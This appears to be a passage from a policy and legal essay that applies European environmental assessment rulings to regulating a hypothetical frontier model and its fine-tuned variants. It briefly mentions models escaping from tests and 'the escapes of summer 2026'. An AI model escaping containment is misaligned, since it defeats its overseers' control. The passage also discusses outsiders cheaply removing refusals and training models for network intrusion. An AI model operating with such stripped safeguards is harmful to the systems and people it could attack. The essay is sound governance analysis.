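An assessor can estimate an oil field's emissions by multiplying the expected number of barrels by a standard figure, because the result hardly depends on who burns the oil or why. Model M is more like steel, in that its effects depend almost entirely on who uses it and why. One person may train it to translate a language that large companies ignore, and another may train it to break into hospital computers. The number of downloads is a poor measure of the harm, since a million may do no damage while a single malicious one does a great deal.

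Some changes to a model are predictable. Someone will almost certainly remove the refusals of a popular open model, as people have done with many others. The developer can make such a version itself and test it, so the assessor doesn't have to guess the result. A skilled team can also fine-tune the model for hacking or biology on a realistic budget and measure how much it improves.

Tse and colleagues want developers to examine "a distribution of possible downstream model variants" before release, including the worst case. The EFTA Court suggested a similar approach for oil, based on the range of likely uses. Tse and colleagues would also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower measured level of ability than a hosted one.

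The estimate can't include all fine-tuning by others. If an outside company spent a year training Model M on valuable private data from its own laboratories, the developer could not reasonably have predicted the result. Such training is more like building an aircraft from someone else's steel, so it makes sense to treat it as a new project.

Another difference is legal, and testing can't remove it. People buy oil mainly to burn it, but using a model to attack a hospital is a crime that someone chooses to commit. The developer's state could compare the attack to the wartime use of stockpiled weapons, which the International Law Commission's articles don't cover. This argument doesn't work for the hospital that accidentally weakened its model's safeguards, because nobody there decided to cause harm.

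### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act calls the person or company responsible for a general-purpose model its "provider". Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who alters such a model becomes its provider only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the alteration used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

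For Model M, a third of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, some 170,000 times the outsider's 10^21. That much compute would take about 200 years on the same 64 chips. Even on the developer's 100,000 chips, it would take 48 days and cost at least $170 million.

Outsiders who don't know the original compute and can't estimate it use a third of 10^25 instead if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, as Model M would. For other general-purpose models, they use a third of 10^23.

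| Situation | Outsider becomes a provider above | Multiple of 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model M, original compute known | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 170,000 |
| Model M, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,300 |
| A model without systemic risk, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 33 |

The threshold for altering Model M is therefore fifty times lower for an outsider who can't find out the model's compute. This gives the outsider a good reason to find out. By publishing the figure, a developer keeps most people who alter its model from falling under the rules.

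The threshold is deliberately high. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify models should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and most fine-tuning falls outside the rule. An outsider who passes the threshold must document only the changes, but with a model like Model M, they must also notify the Commission and assess the systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the original provider may still have its own duties alongside the outsider's.

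The rule is right not to require a full assessment from every outsider. If it did, a student who teaches a model a neglected language would face the same paperwork as a large company, and officials would have to read thousands of reports about harmless changes. Making the threshold relative also has some logic, because training on the same amount of text takes more compute with a larger model, and the Commission did not want to penalise people for working with one.

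The rule is much less sensible about risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that the most dangerous changes, those that remove safeguards, take so little compute that they fall below any such threshold. The threshold also rises with the size of the original model. An outsider can use 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^25 FLOP before the rule applies, and fifty times as much to modify Model M. If the gap between the guarded and unguarded versions grows with size, as the evidence cited by Tse and colleagues suggests, outsiders can use the most compute, without the rule applying, on the models that become most dangerous when altered.

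The Commission partly addresses this gap by explaining that, above the threshold, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the alteration will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee at least some smaller alterations and should include them in its assessment. On that view, the outsider's eleven hours fall under Model M's first assessment. The one-third rule then causes little harm, provided that the developer has tested altered versions of the model. Judging by Casper and colleagues' findings, most developers of open models have not reported doing so.

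### Thresholds based on ability or purpose

The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative, so the Commission could more directly apply the standard behind it, a significant change in capabilities or risk. Suppose three outsiders each use 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune Model M, little enough that the compute rule exempts all three. The first teaches the model to draft contracts in a neglected language, the second removes its refusals, and the third trains it to break into company networks, raising its success rate from 20% to 60%.

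A threshold based on ability would cover the network intruder but not the translator. Whether it covered the person who removed the refusals would depend on which version of the model was used for comparison. The altered model can give users dangerous help that Model M as published would refuse, but it may have no new abilities compared with a laboratory version without refusals. A regulator should therefore measure the help the altered model gives users as well as its underlying abilities.

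This threshold is hard to apply because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes far more time and expertise than the fine-tuning itself. Someone planning a crime won't run such tests, and the translator doesn't have the means to. The threshold would be workable only for companies with the staff to run the tests, or if a public body ran them for everyone else.

A threshold based on purpose is easier to apply, because people know what they are trying to do before they start. A law could require an assessment from anyone who trains a model to remove safeguards, attack computer systems or work with dangerous pathogens, however little compute they use. The assessment could then take place before training, as required, which is impossible with a test of the finished model. But the law would not cover the hospital, which had no harmful purpose. It would cover security researchers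 who train a model to find flaws so that they can fix them, so it would need a quick procedure for legitimate work.

Criminals would ignore either threshold, and the one-third rule too. An outsider's assessment can prevent careless harm, but only the original developer and its state can do much about deliberate harm, by deciding what the published weights contain.

The thresholds work better together. A project's purpose could determine who must report before training starts, and the model's abilities could determine which of those cases need a full assessment. A compute limit would still be useful for very large projects, such as the year of training on private data. Cursor's Composer 1.5 used so much reinforcement learning that it would probably meet even the one-third test if its base model came from another developer.

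### Two states of origin

The developer's state and the outsider's state can both have a duty to assess the same harm. In a case about oil, the EFTA Court held that the same effect may appear in the assessments of several projects, and that a possible later assessment does not excuse leaving the effect out of an earlier one. It also distinguished assessment from the Paris Agreement's accounting, which avoids counting the same emissions twice. If two states each assess the same risk, they do some unnecessary work but don't create a double-counting problem.

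Before Model M is published, the developer's state should assess the alterations that a competent outsider could foreseeably make. If an outsider goes beyond what the first assessment covered, the outsider's state should require a new one. This is much like how a major change by the original developer is treated, except that a different government has to give permission.

Due diligence doesn't require a developer's government to guarantee that strangers won't misuse the model, and the duty to assess doesn't require it to refuse publication. Likewise, in *Finch*, the council could still approve the wells once it had considered the emissions.

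The outsider's government has a harder task, because it can't notice eleven hours of training on 64 chips among all the other jobs that computing companies run for their customers. Since the duty depends on what a government knew or ought to have known, it would rarely be at fault for missing a run of this size. If the outsider lives in one country and rents chips in another, the two governments may disagree about which is the state of origin. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many stages of modification in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

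Governments have a better chance of intervening when someone republishes an altered model. Most people who want a model without safeguards will download an existing one, usually from a public platform. A state could require platforms on its territory to check models advertised as having no safeguards. Casper and colleagues warn that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of them is expensive. Checking only altered versions of the most capable models would be more manageable, though it wouldn't stop people from sharing files privately.

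The two states also need to share information. The outsider's government can't tell whether a change goes beyond the first assessment unless it has seen at least a summary of that assessment. The developer's state should therefore tell the outsider's government which altered versions the assessors tested and how dangerous they were, but withhold details that would help someone make them. If the developer's state never required those tests, the outsider's government would have to assess a two-trillion-parameter model from scratch, which few countries have the staff or computers to do.

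## One assessment or several: what the law says about projects approved in steps

By the time Model M's weights are public, its government could have asked for an assessment at five points: before pretraining, before the first run in which the model acts through software tools, before staff use it, before the hosted release and before publication. It would be wasteful to study everything at all five points, but risky to do so only once. European courts have dealt with this problem for over twenty years in cases about quarries, roads and oil fields. Their rulings apply EU law or human rights law, so they don't bind a government that is considering an AI model under customary law. But they explain how to divide an assessment among several permits in much more detail than the International Court of Justice, which has said little about it.

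### A quarry and a leisure complex

The basic rule comes from *Wells* (2004), a European Court of Justice case. Conygar Quarry in England had a mining permit from 1947 and had long been dormant when Delena Wells bought a house on the road between its two halves. Under a 1991 law, the owners could restart work only if they registered the old permit and had new conditions set for it. The government set 54 conditions in 1997, and local officials approved the remaining details in 1999. Nobody considered whether to assess the effects of reopening the quarry, even though the site was environmentally very sensitive.

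The British government argued that the real decision dated from 1947 and that the later ones only regulated details. The court disagreed, because without the later decisions the owners would have had no right to work the quarry. Together, those decisions replaced "the very substance" of the old permit and amounted to a new one. The court also held that when one decision sets the limits of a project (the principal decision) and another fills in the details within those limits (the implementing decision), the authorities must assess the project's effects at the principal decision. They may leave an effect until the implementing decision only if they can't identify it earlier.

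The European Court of Justice's *Diane Barker v London Borough of Bromley* (2006) concerned a leisure complex planned for Crystal Palace Park in London. The council decided that the project needed no assessment and gave outline permission in March 1998, leaving some details for later. The details that the developer supplied in January 1999 included 18 cinemas, several restaurants and a rooftop car park for up to 950 cars. Some councillors then wanted an assessment, but they were advised that English law allowed one only at the outline stage.

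The court held that EU law requires an assessment at the second stage if likely significant effects become apparent only then. That assessment must cover everything not yet assessed and anything that needs to be reassessed. The court also held that a state's own law does not determine which decisions count as permission. A government therefore can't avoid an assessment by calling an important decision a technical approval.

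For Model M, this rule favours starting the assessment before pretraining. Suppose the government permits the whole sequence in advance and sets limits on compute, tools and scores on dangerous tasks. That permission is the principal decision, so officials must then assess every effect they can identify, including the risk of theft and the choice of training data. They can assess the model's exact skills later. If the developer later asks to exceed the limits, its request is more than a matter of detail and resembles the new permit for the quarry. The International Law Commission's rule on major changes would lead to the same result.

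Before anyone trains Model M, assessors can identify the danger that it will help someone make a biological weapon, even if they can only guess how much it will help. A developer might argue that nobody can identify the model's most serious effects before training, but this confuses identifying an effect with measuring it. The wording of *Wells* gives the developer some support, because the court's formal answer calls for an assessment as soon as it is possible to identify and assess "all the effects". But if that meant waiting until every effect was known, a government could postpone almost any assessment of a new technology. *Barker* suggests a more sensible reading, since a second assessment of whatever remains makes sense only if the first could cover part of the project.

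### Splitting a project to avoid assessment

A developer may also try to avoid assessment by splitting a large project into smaller ones. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (European Court of Justice, 2008), Madrid was rebuilding nearly all of its urban ring road and moving parts of it underground. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of existing road. The city treated the scheme as 15 separate projects, only one of which was over the limit. By some estimates, the whole scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%.

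The court held that splitting a project can't defeat the purpose of the law, and that the authorities must consider the parts' combined effect. It left the Spanish court to decide whether the 15 projects belonged together, based on how close they were to one another, how similar they were and how they interacted. It also said that an assessment must cover traffic on the finished road as well as the building work. Madrid's argument that the scheme would benefit the environment was irrelevant to whether it needed an assessment.

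Suppose a country required a permit for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Model M's developer could divide pretraining into six runs of about 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, each starting from the weights the previous run produced. Under the Madrid criteria, these would clearly be one project, because each run continues the one before it. California and the EU already prevent the simplest form of splitting by adding up a model's training compute. A harder case is when several outsiders each stay below the EU's one-third threshold but together change a model a great deal, because nobody has deliberately split a project.

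The Madrid court's other points also apply to AI. Assessing only the electricity, water and noise of a training run would be like assessing roadworks without considering the cars that will use the road. A developer could not avoid an assessment by promising that its model will help doctors, although officials could consider that benefit when deciding whether to give permission.

### Ten licences in the Barents Sea

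Oil exploration, the subject of the European Court of Human Rights' *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), is a closer comparison with AI than a ring road is. An oil company exploring a new area doesn't know whether it will find anything, whereas a council knows roughly what its road will be like. Norway approves offshore oil and gas in three stages. Parliament first opens an area, after the energy ministry has assessed the likely effects. The ministry then awards licences that let companies explore, and needs no new assessment to do so. A company that finds enough oil or gas submits a production plan, normally with its own assessment, and can't start production until the ministry approves the plan.

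In June 2016 the ministry awarded ten licences in the Barents Sea to thirteen companies. This ended a licensing round that had begun in August 2013 (Svendsen and Johansen, 2026). The earlier assessment for the south-eastern part of the sea had not worked out the climate effects of burning exported oil and gas, which causes around 95% of the emissions from Norwegian petroleum. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth asked the courts to cancel the licences.

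Norway's Supreme Court upheld the oil licences in December 2020 by eleven votes to four. The majority reasoned that production could not begin before 2030, that nobody knew whether the area held oil worth extracting, and that exploration itself would cause no significant emissions. It concluded that the climate effects would be better studied when a company asked to start production. Justice Webster, writing for the minority, thought the government should have studied rough scenarios before opening the area. She doubted this would have changed the political decision, but she thought finishing an assessment before the harm occurs was not enough.

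The companies found nothing profitable and gave back all ten licences. Norway told the European Court of Human Rights that the licences would therefore cause no emissions. The court still heard the case, because people's right to know about a risk does not depend on whether it later materialises. It also noted that Norway had since licensed part of the same area again, leading to two significant gas finds.

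The court decided the case on 28 October 2025 under the right to private and family life. It held that a state must make an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment before it authorises an activity that could seriously harm people through climate change. For an oil project, the assessment must estimate the emissions from burning the oil at home and abroad, and officials must consult the public while all options are still open. The court agreed that the process behind the 2016 licences had not been fully comprehensive, but it found no violation because Norway could make up for the omission at the production stage.

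The court did not present its reasons as a general test, but four of them could apply to any project that a government approves in steps:

- A full assessment would still take place before production.
- The government could refuse permission, and the constitution would require it to refuse if climate and environmental considerations demanded this.
- An exploration licence gave a company no right to have its production plan approved.
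- People affected by the project would receive the assessment in time to challenge the approval.

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which intervened in the case, doubted that an assessment at the production stage would make much difference. It told the court that the ministry had only ever refused two production plans. In December 2020, 88 fields were active. The low number of refusals suggests that a project that gets this far will almost always go ahead, though the power to refuse may still have some effect, since companies may drop hopeless plans or change them after talking to officials. The network also said that since December 2020 the ministry had excused as many projects from submitting a plan as it had approved.

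The court accepted that widespread use of such waivers would defeat the purpose of an assessment. It took reassurance from the Supreme Court's judgment, a ruling by the EFTA Court and a government promise to assess combustion emissions in future. It did not respond to the point about refusals. *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) criticises the court's own judgment because it risks normalising a decision to "fix it later", when companies have found the oil and are ready to extract it.

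Events in Norway give this criticism some support. The government made its promise in April 2022. In June 2023 the energy ministry approved two North Sea fields, Tyrving and Yggdrasil, although their environmental impact assessments did not cover the climate effects of burning the oil and gas. It had approved a third field, Breidablikk, in 2021, based on 2013 assessments with the same gap. In its May 2026 decision not to withdraw the three approvals, the ministry said it had calculated combustion emissions in its own casework since autumn 2021 (Energidepartementet, 2026). The state also argued in court that it had since corrected any procedural errors, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Klimasøksmålet om tre oljefelt i Nordsjøen starter i Høyesterett*.

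Drugmand's *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled all three approvals unlawful on 13 November 2026. In one sense this supports the European judges, since a national court did enforce the later assessment. However, B.T.'s *Klimaaktivister vinder sag om oliefelter i Norges højesteret* (2026) reports that the ruling does not stop companies from using the fields. Two were already producing when the case was in the appeal court, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway Court Rules Against Oilfield Developments*.

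### Whether an AI assessment could wait until release

A government might rely on *Greenpeace Nordic* to postpone its assessment of Model M from training to release. It would first need a law that guaranteed a full assessment at release, which the American disclosure laws and the EU's voluntary code don't do. Even under such a law, the model would go unassessed if the company never released it. In Norway, a company that never submits a production plan normally produces no oil, so the missing assessment does little harm. But an AI company can let Model M work on real computer systems without ever releasing it.

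The government would also need the power to refuse a release, which American and European officials lack today. Officials who had this power might rarely use it, because by release the company will have paid for the training, and investors, customers and perhaps ministers will want the model on the market. A government could make the threat of refusal more credible by announcing before training which test results would lead it to refuse.

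The condition that an early licence creates no right to later approval may be harder to meet than it seems. Governments don't issue training permits, but where a developer needs no permit to release a model either, it can release the model unless a law forbids it. Norwegian law also bars a company from signing major contracts or starting to build before approval without the ministry's consent, so that exploration doesn't involve too much expense. A country could similarly ban developers from selling access to a model before officials approve it. But it could not postpone the cost of training, because the model has to exist before anyone can test it.

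Leaving enough time for a challenge is the hardest condition to meet. The Norwegian judges expected at least 14 years to pass between the licences and production, whereas Model M could be ready within months. The lawsuit over the three North Sea fields took more than three years and four months from filing to the final ruling, long enough for Model M's developer to repeat its pretraining run eight times.

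Emergency orders can help, but the Norwegian courts disagreed about them for more than a year. A district court prohibited further permits for the three fields in January 2024. The appeal court suspended that order in March and held in October that courts had no power to issue such orders in oil and gas cases. The Supreme Court of Norway overturned that decision in April 2025 (*HR-2025-677-A*).

A late court victory may not achieve much either. The Madrid road was almost finished by the time of the ruling, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*. EU and EFTA law allow a state to carry out a missing assessment during a project or even after it is complete, provided that the state is not doing so to get around the rules and that the assessment covers the harm already done.

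States don't always do this. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of EU rulings, includes a case in which the European Court of Justice found in 2008 that Ireland had not properly assessed a wind farm. More than eleven years later, Ireland still had not done so, and the court ordered it to pay €5 million, plus €15,000 for each further day of delay. Ireland could still assess the wind farm and require changes, but no court could undo the publication of Model M's weights. A law that postponed the assessment would therefore need a fixed waiting period between the assessment and the release, long enough for a court to hear an urgent case.

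Foreign governments would need that time too. Norwegian rules require the ministry to send the proposed scope of the assessment to a state that may suffer significant harm, no later than when it consults people in Norway. Without such a rule for AI, a neighbouring government might not learn about Model M until its launch is announced.

### Whether training is like exploration

Pretraining resembles oil exploration because the company spends a great deal to find out what it can get. In both, success increases the possible harm. A larger oil field leads to more emissions, and a model that is better at coding is often better at breaking into computers. Failure can also be useful later. A company that gives up a licence leaves behind a better map of the seabed, just as a developer that scraps a model has learned something about training the next one.

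The comparison is weaker for harm during the early stage. Norway's Supreme Court accepted postponement partly because exploration drilling causes minimal emissions and carries only a low risk of an uncontrolled blowout. The European Court of Human Rights did not list this among its main reasons, but its argument depends on it, because refusing a production plan prevents nearly all the harm only if little has occurred by then. Oil stays under the seabed until someone extracts it, whereas a thief could copy and run Model M once it exists. The escapes of summer 2026 also happened without anyone releasing a model.

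Pretraining on well-guarded computers is fairly similar to oil exploration, and the main danger is theft. Norway studied the risk of oil spills and blowouts before it opened the south-east Barents Sea, so the comparison still supports assessing the risk of theft early. The comparison fails once the model starts using software tools, because a test or a reinforcement learning run can then damage someone else's systems. *Greenpeace Nordic* therefore supports waiting until after pretraining to measure Model M's abilities, but not waiting until release.

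### Three designs for Model M

Suppose the government can refuse permission at any point where it requires an assessment. A full assessment takes three months to write, and other states then use all six months to reply. Before pretraining, assessors predict that Model M will succeed in between 5% and 50% of attempts to break into simulated company networks. Reinforcement learning later raises the actual rate to 60%. The government might respond in three ways.

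The government could rely on a single assessment before pretraining. Officials could then reject the run, ask for a smaller one or require different data. The company would wait up to nine months, or less if it wrote the assessment while planning the run. If its 100,000 chips stood idle during the six months of replies, that alone would cost between about $650 million and $1.3 billion at the prices assumed earlier, more than the run, but the company could use the chips for other work. The larger problem is that the company would already have its permission when the success rate reaches 60%, and nothing would require it to go back to the government.

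With a single assessment before release, officials would see the 60% result and could refuse the release or limit it to customers they trust. By then, the model would have been on the company's computers with this skill for weeks or months, and staff might have been using it. If officials wanted dangerous material removed from the pretraining data, the developer would have to repeat the whole run. The finished model would also have to wait up to nine months while competitors released theirs, so the company would press officials hard to hurry.

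The government could instead require a full assessment before pretraining and an update before each of four later steps: the first run with software tools, staff use, the hosted release and publication. Suppose the first assessment sets a limit of 20% on the break-in tests. The developer tests the model during reinforcement learning and must stop the run when the model exceeds that limit. Officials can then let the run continue on isolated computers, require better security or refuse. The model would reach 60% only if officials had agreed to let the run continue.

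This would cause the same delay at the start as a single early assessment. If each of the four updates took two weeks, they would add eight weeks, although some of that would overlap with testing the company does anyway. If an update revealed a new danger to other countries, the government might have to notify them again and wait up to another six months. Notifying them at all five decisions could take 30 months, which developers would not accept. The design works only if most updates confirm that the model is still within its limits.

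| | One assessment before pretraining | One assessment before release | First assessment with four updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors know | Compute, data and security; dangerous skills only roughly | The finished model's measured skills, its tools and its intended users | A rough forecast at first, then measurements |
| What officials can still refuse | Everything | Release and publication | Every step the company has not yet taken |
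| Harms it comes too early to judge | Misuse of skills gained in later training; accidents with tools added later; harm from altered copies | Misuse by methods that people discover after release | Misuse of published weights by methods that people discover later |
| Harms it comes too late to prevent | None | Theft during training, escapes from tests and damage during staff use | Harm that occurs after one decision and before the next update |
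| Delay | Up to nine months before training | Up to nine months with a finished model waiting | Up to nine months before training, about eight weeks for updates, and more if a new danger appears |

The updated assessment is the best of the three for a model that goes well beyond earlier ones, and it is the closest to the rule in *Wells* and *Barker*, but it takes the most work. If Model M mostly repeated an earlier run, a short check at the start and a fuller assessment before publication might be enough.

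### Whether repeated assessment becomes paperwork

Repeated assessments may become routine. A company that has to file five reports may copy most of the fifth from the fourth, and officials may approve it because they approved the others. Each official can also assume that someone will catch any problem at the next stage. The Norwegian cases give some reason to worry. The ministry approved Breidablikk using assessments that were eight years old, and the environmental groups complained that for smaller fields the ministry put the emissions in a one-page spreadsheet and did not explain their effects.

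In Norway, officials left out the same important question at several stages. Repeated assessment did not cause this failure, because a single early assessment would have left the question out too, as the one for the south-east Barents Sea did. The later stages gave the environmental groups more chances to raise the question in court, and in 2026 they won.

Updates can also be short. Under *Barker*, a later assessment has to cover only what has not been assessed before and what needs assessing again. For Model M, a few pages might be enough to list the limits, the latest test results, any changes to the model or its tools, and any incidents since the last update. If a result exceeded a limit, the developer would automatically have to stop, so stopping would not depend on someone finding the problem in a long report.

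This works only if the results are reliable. A developer could choose easy tests or stop testing once a model had passed, so independent testers should sometimes repeat the measurements without warning. Officials also need enough staff to read even short updates properly. A small team should spend most of its time on decisions that nobody can reverse. For Model M, that means checking routine updates quickly and keeping several weeks free for the decision to publish the weights.
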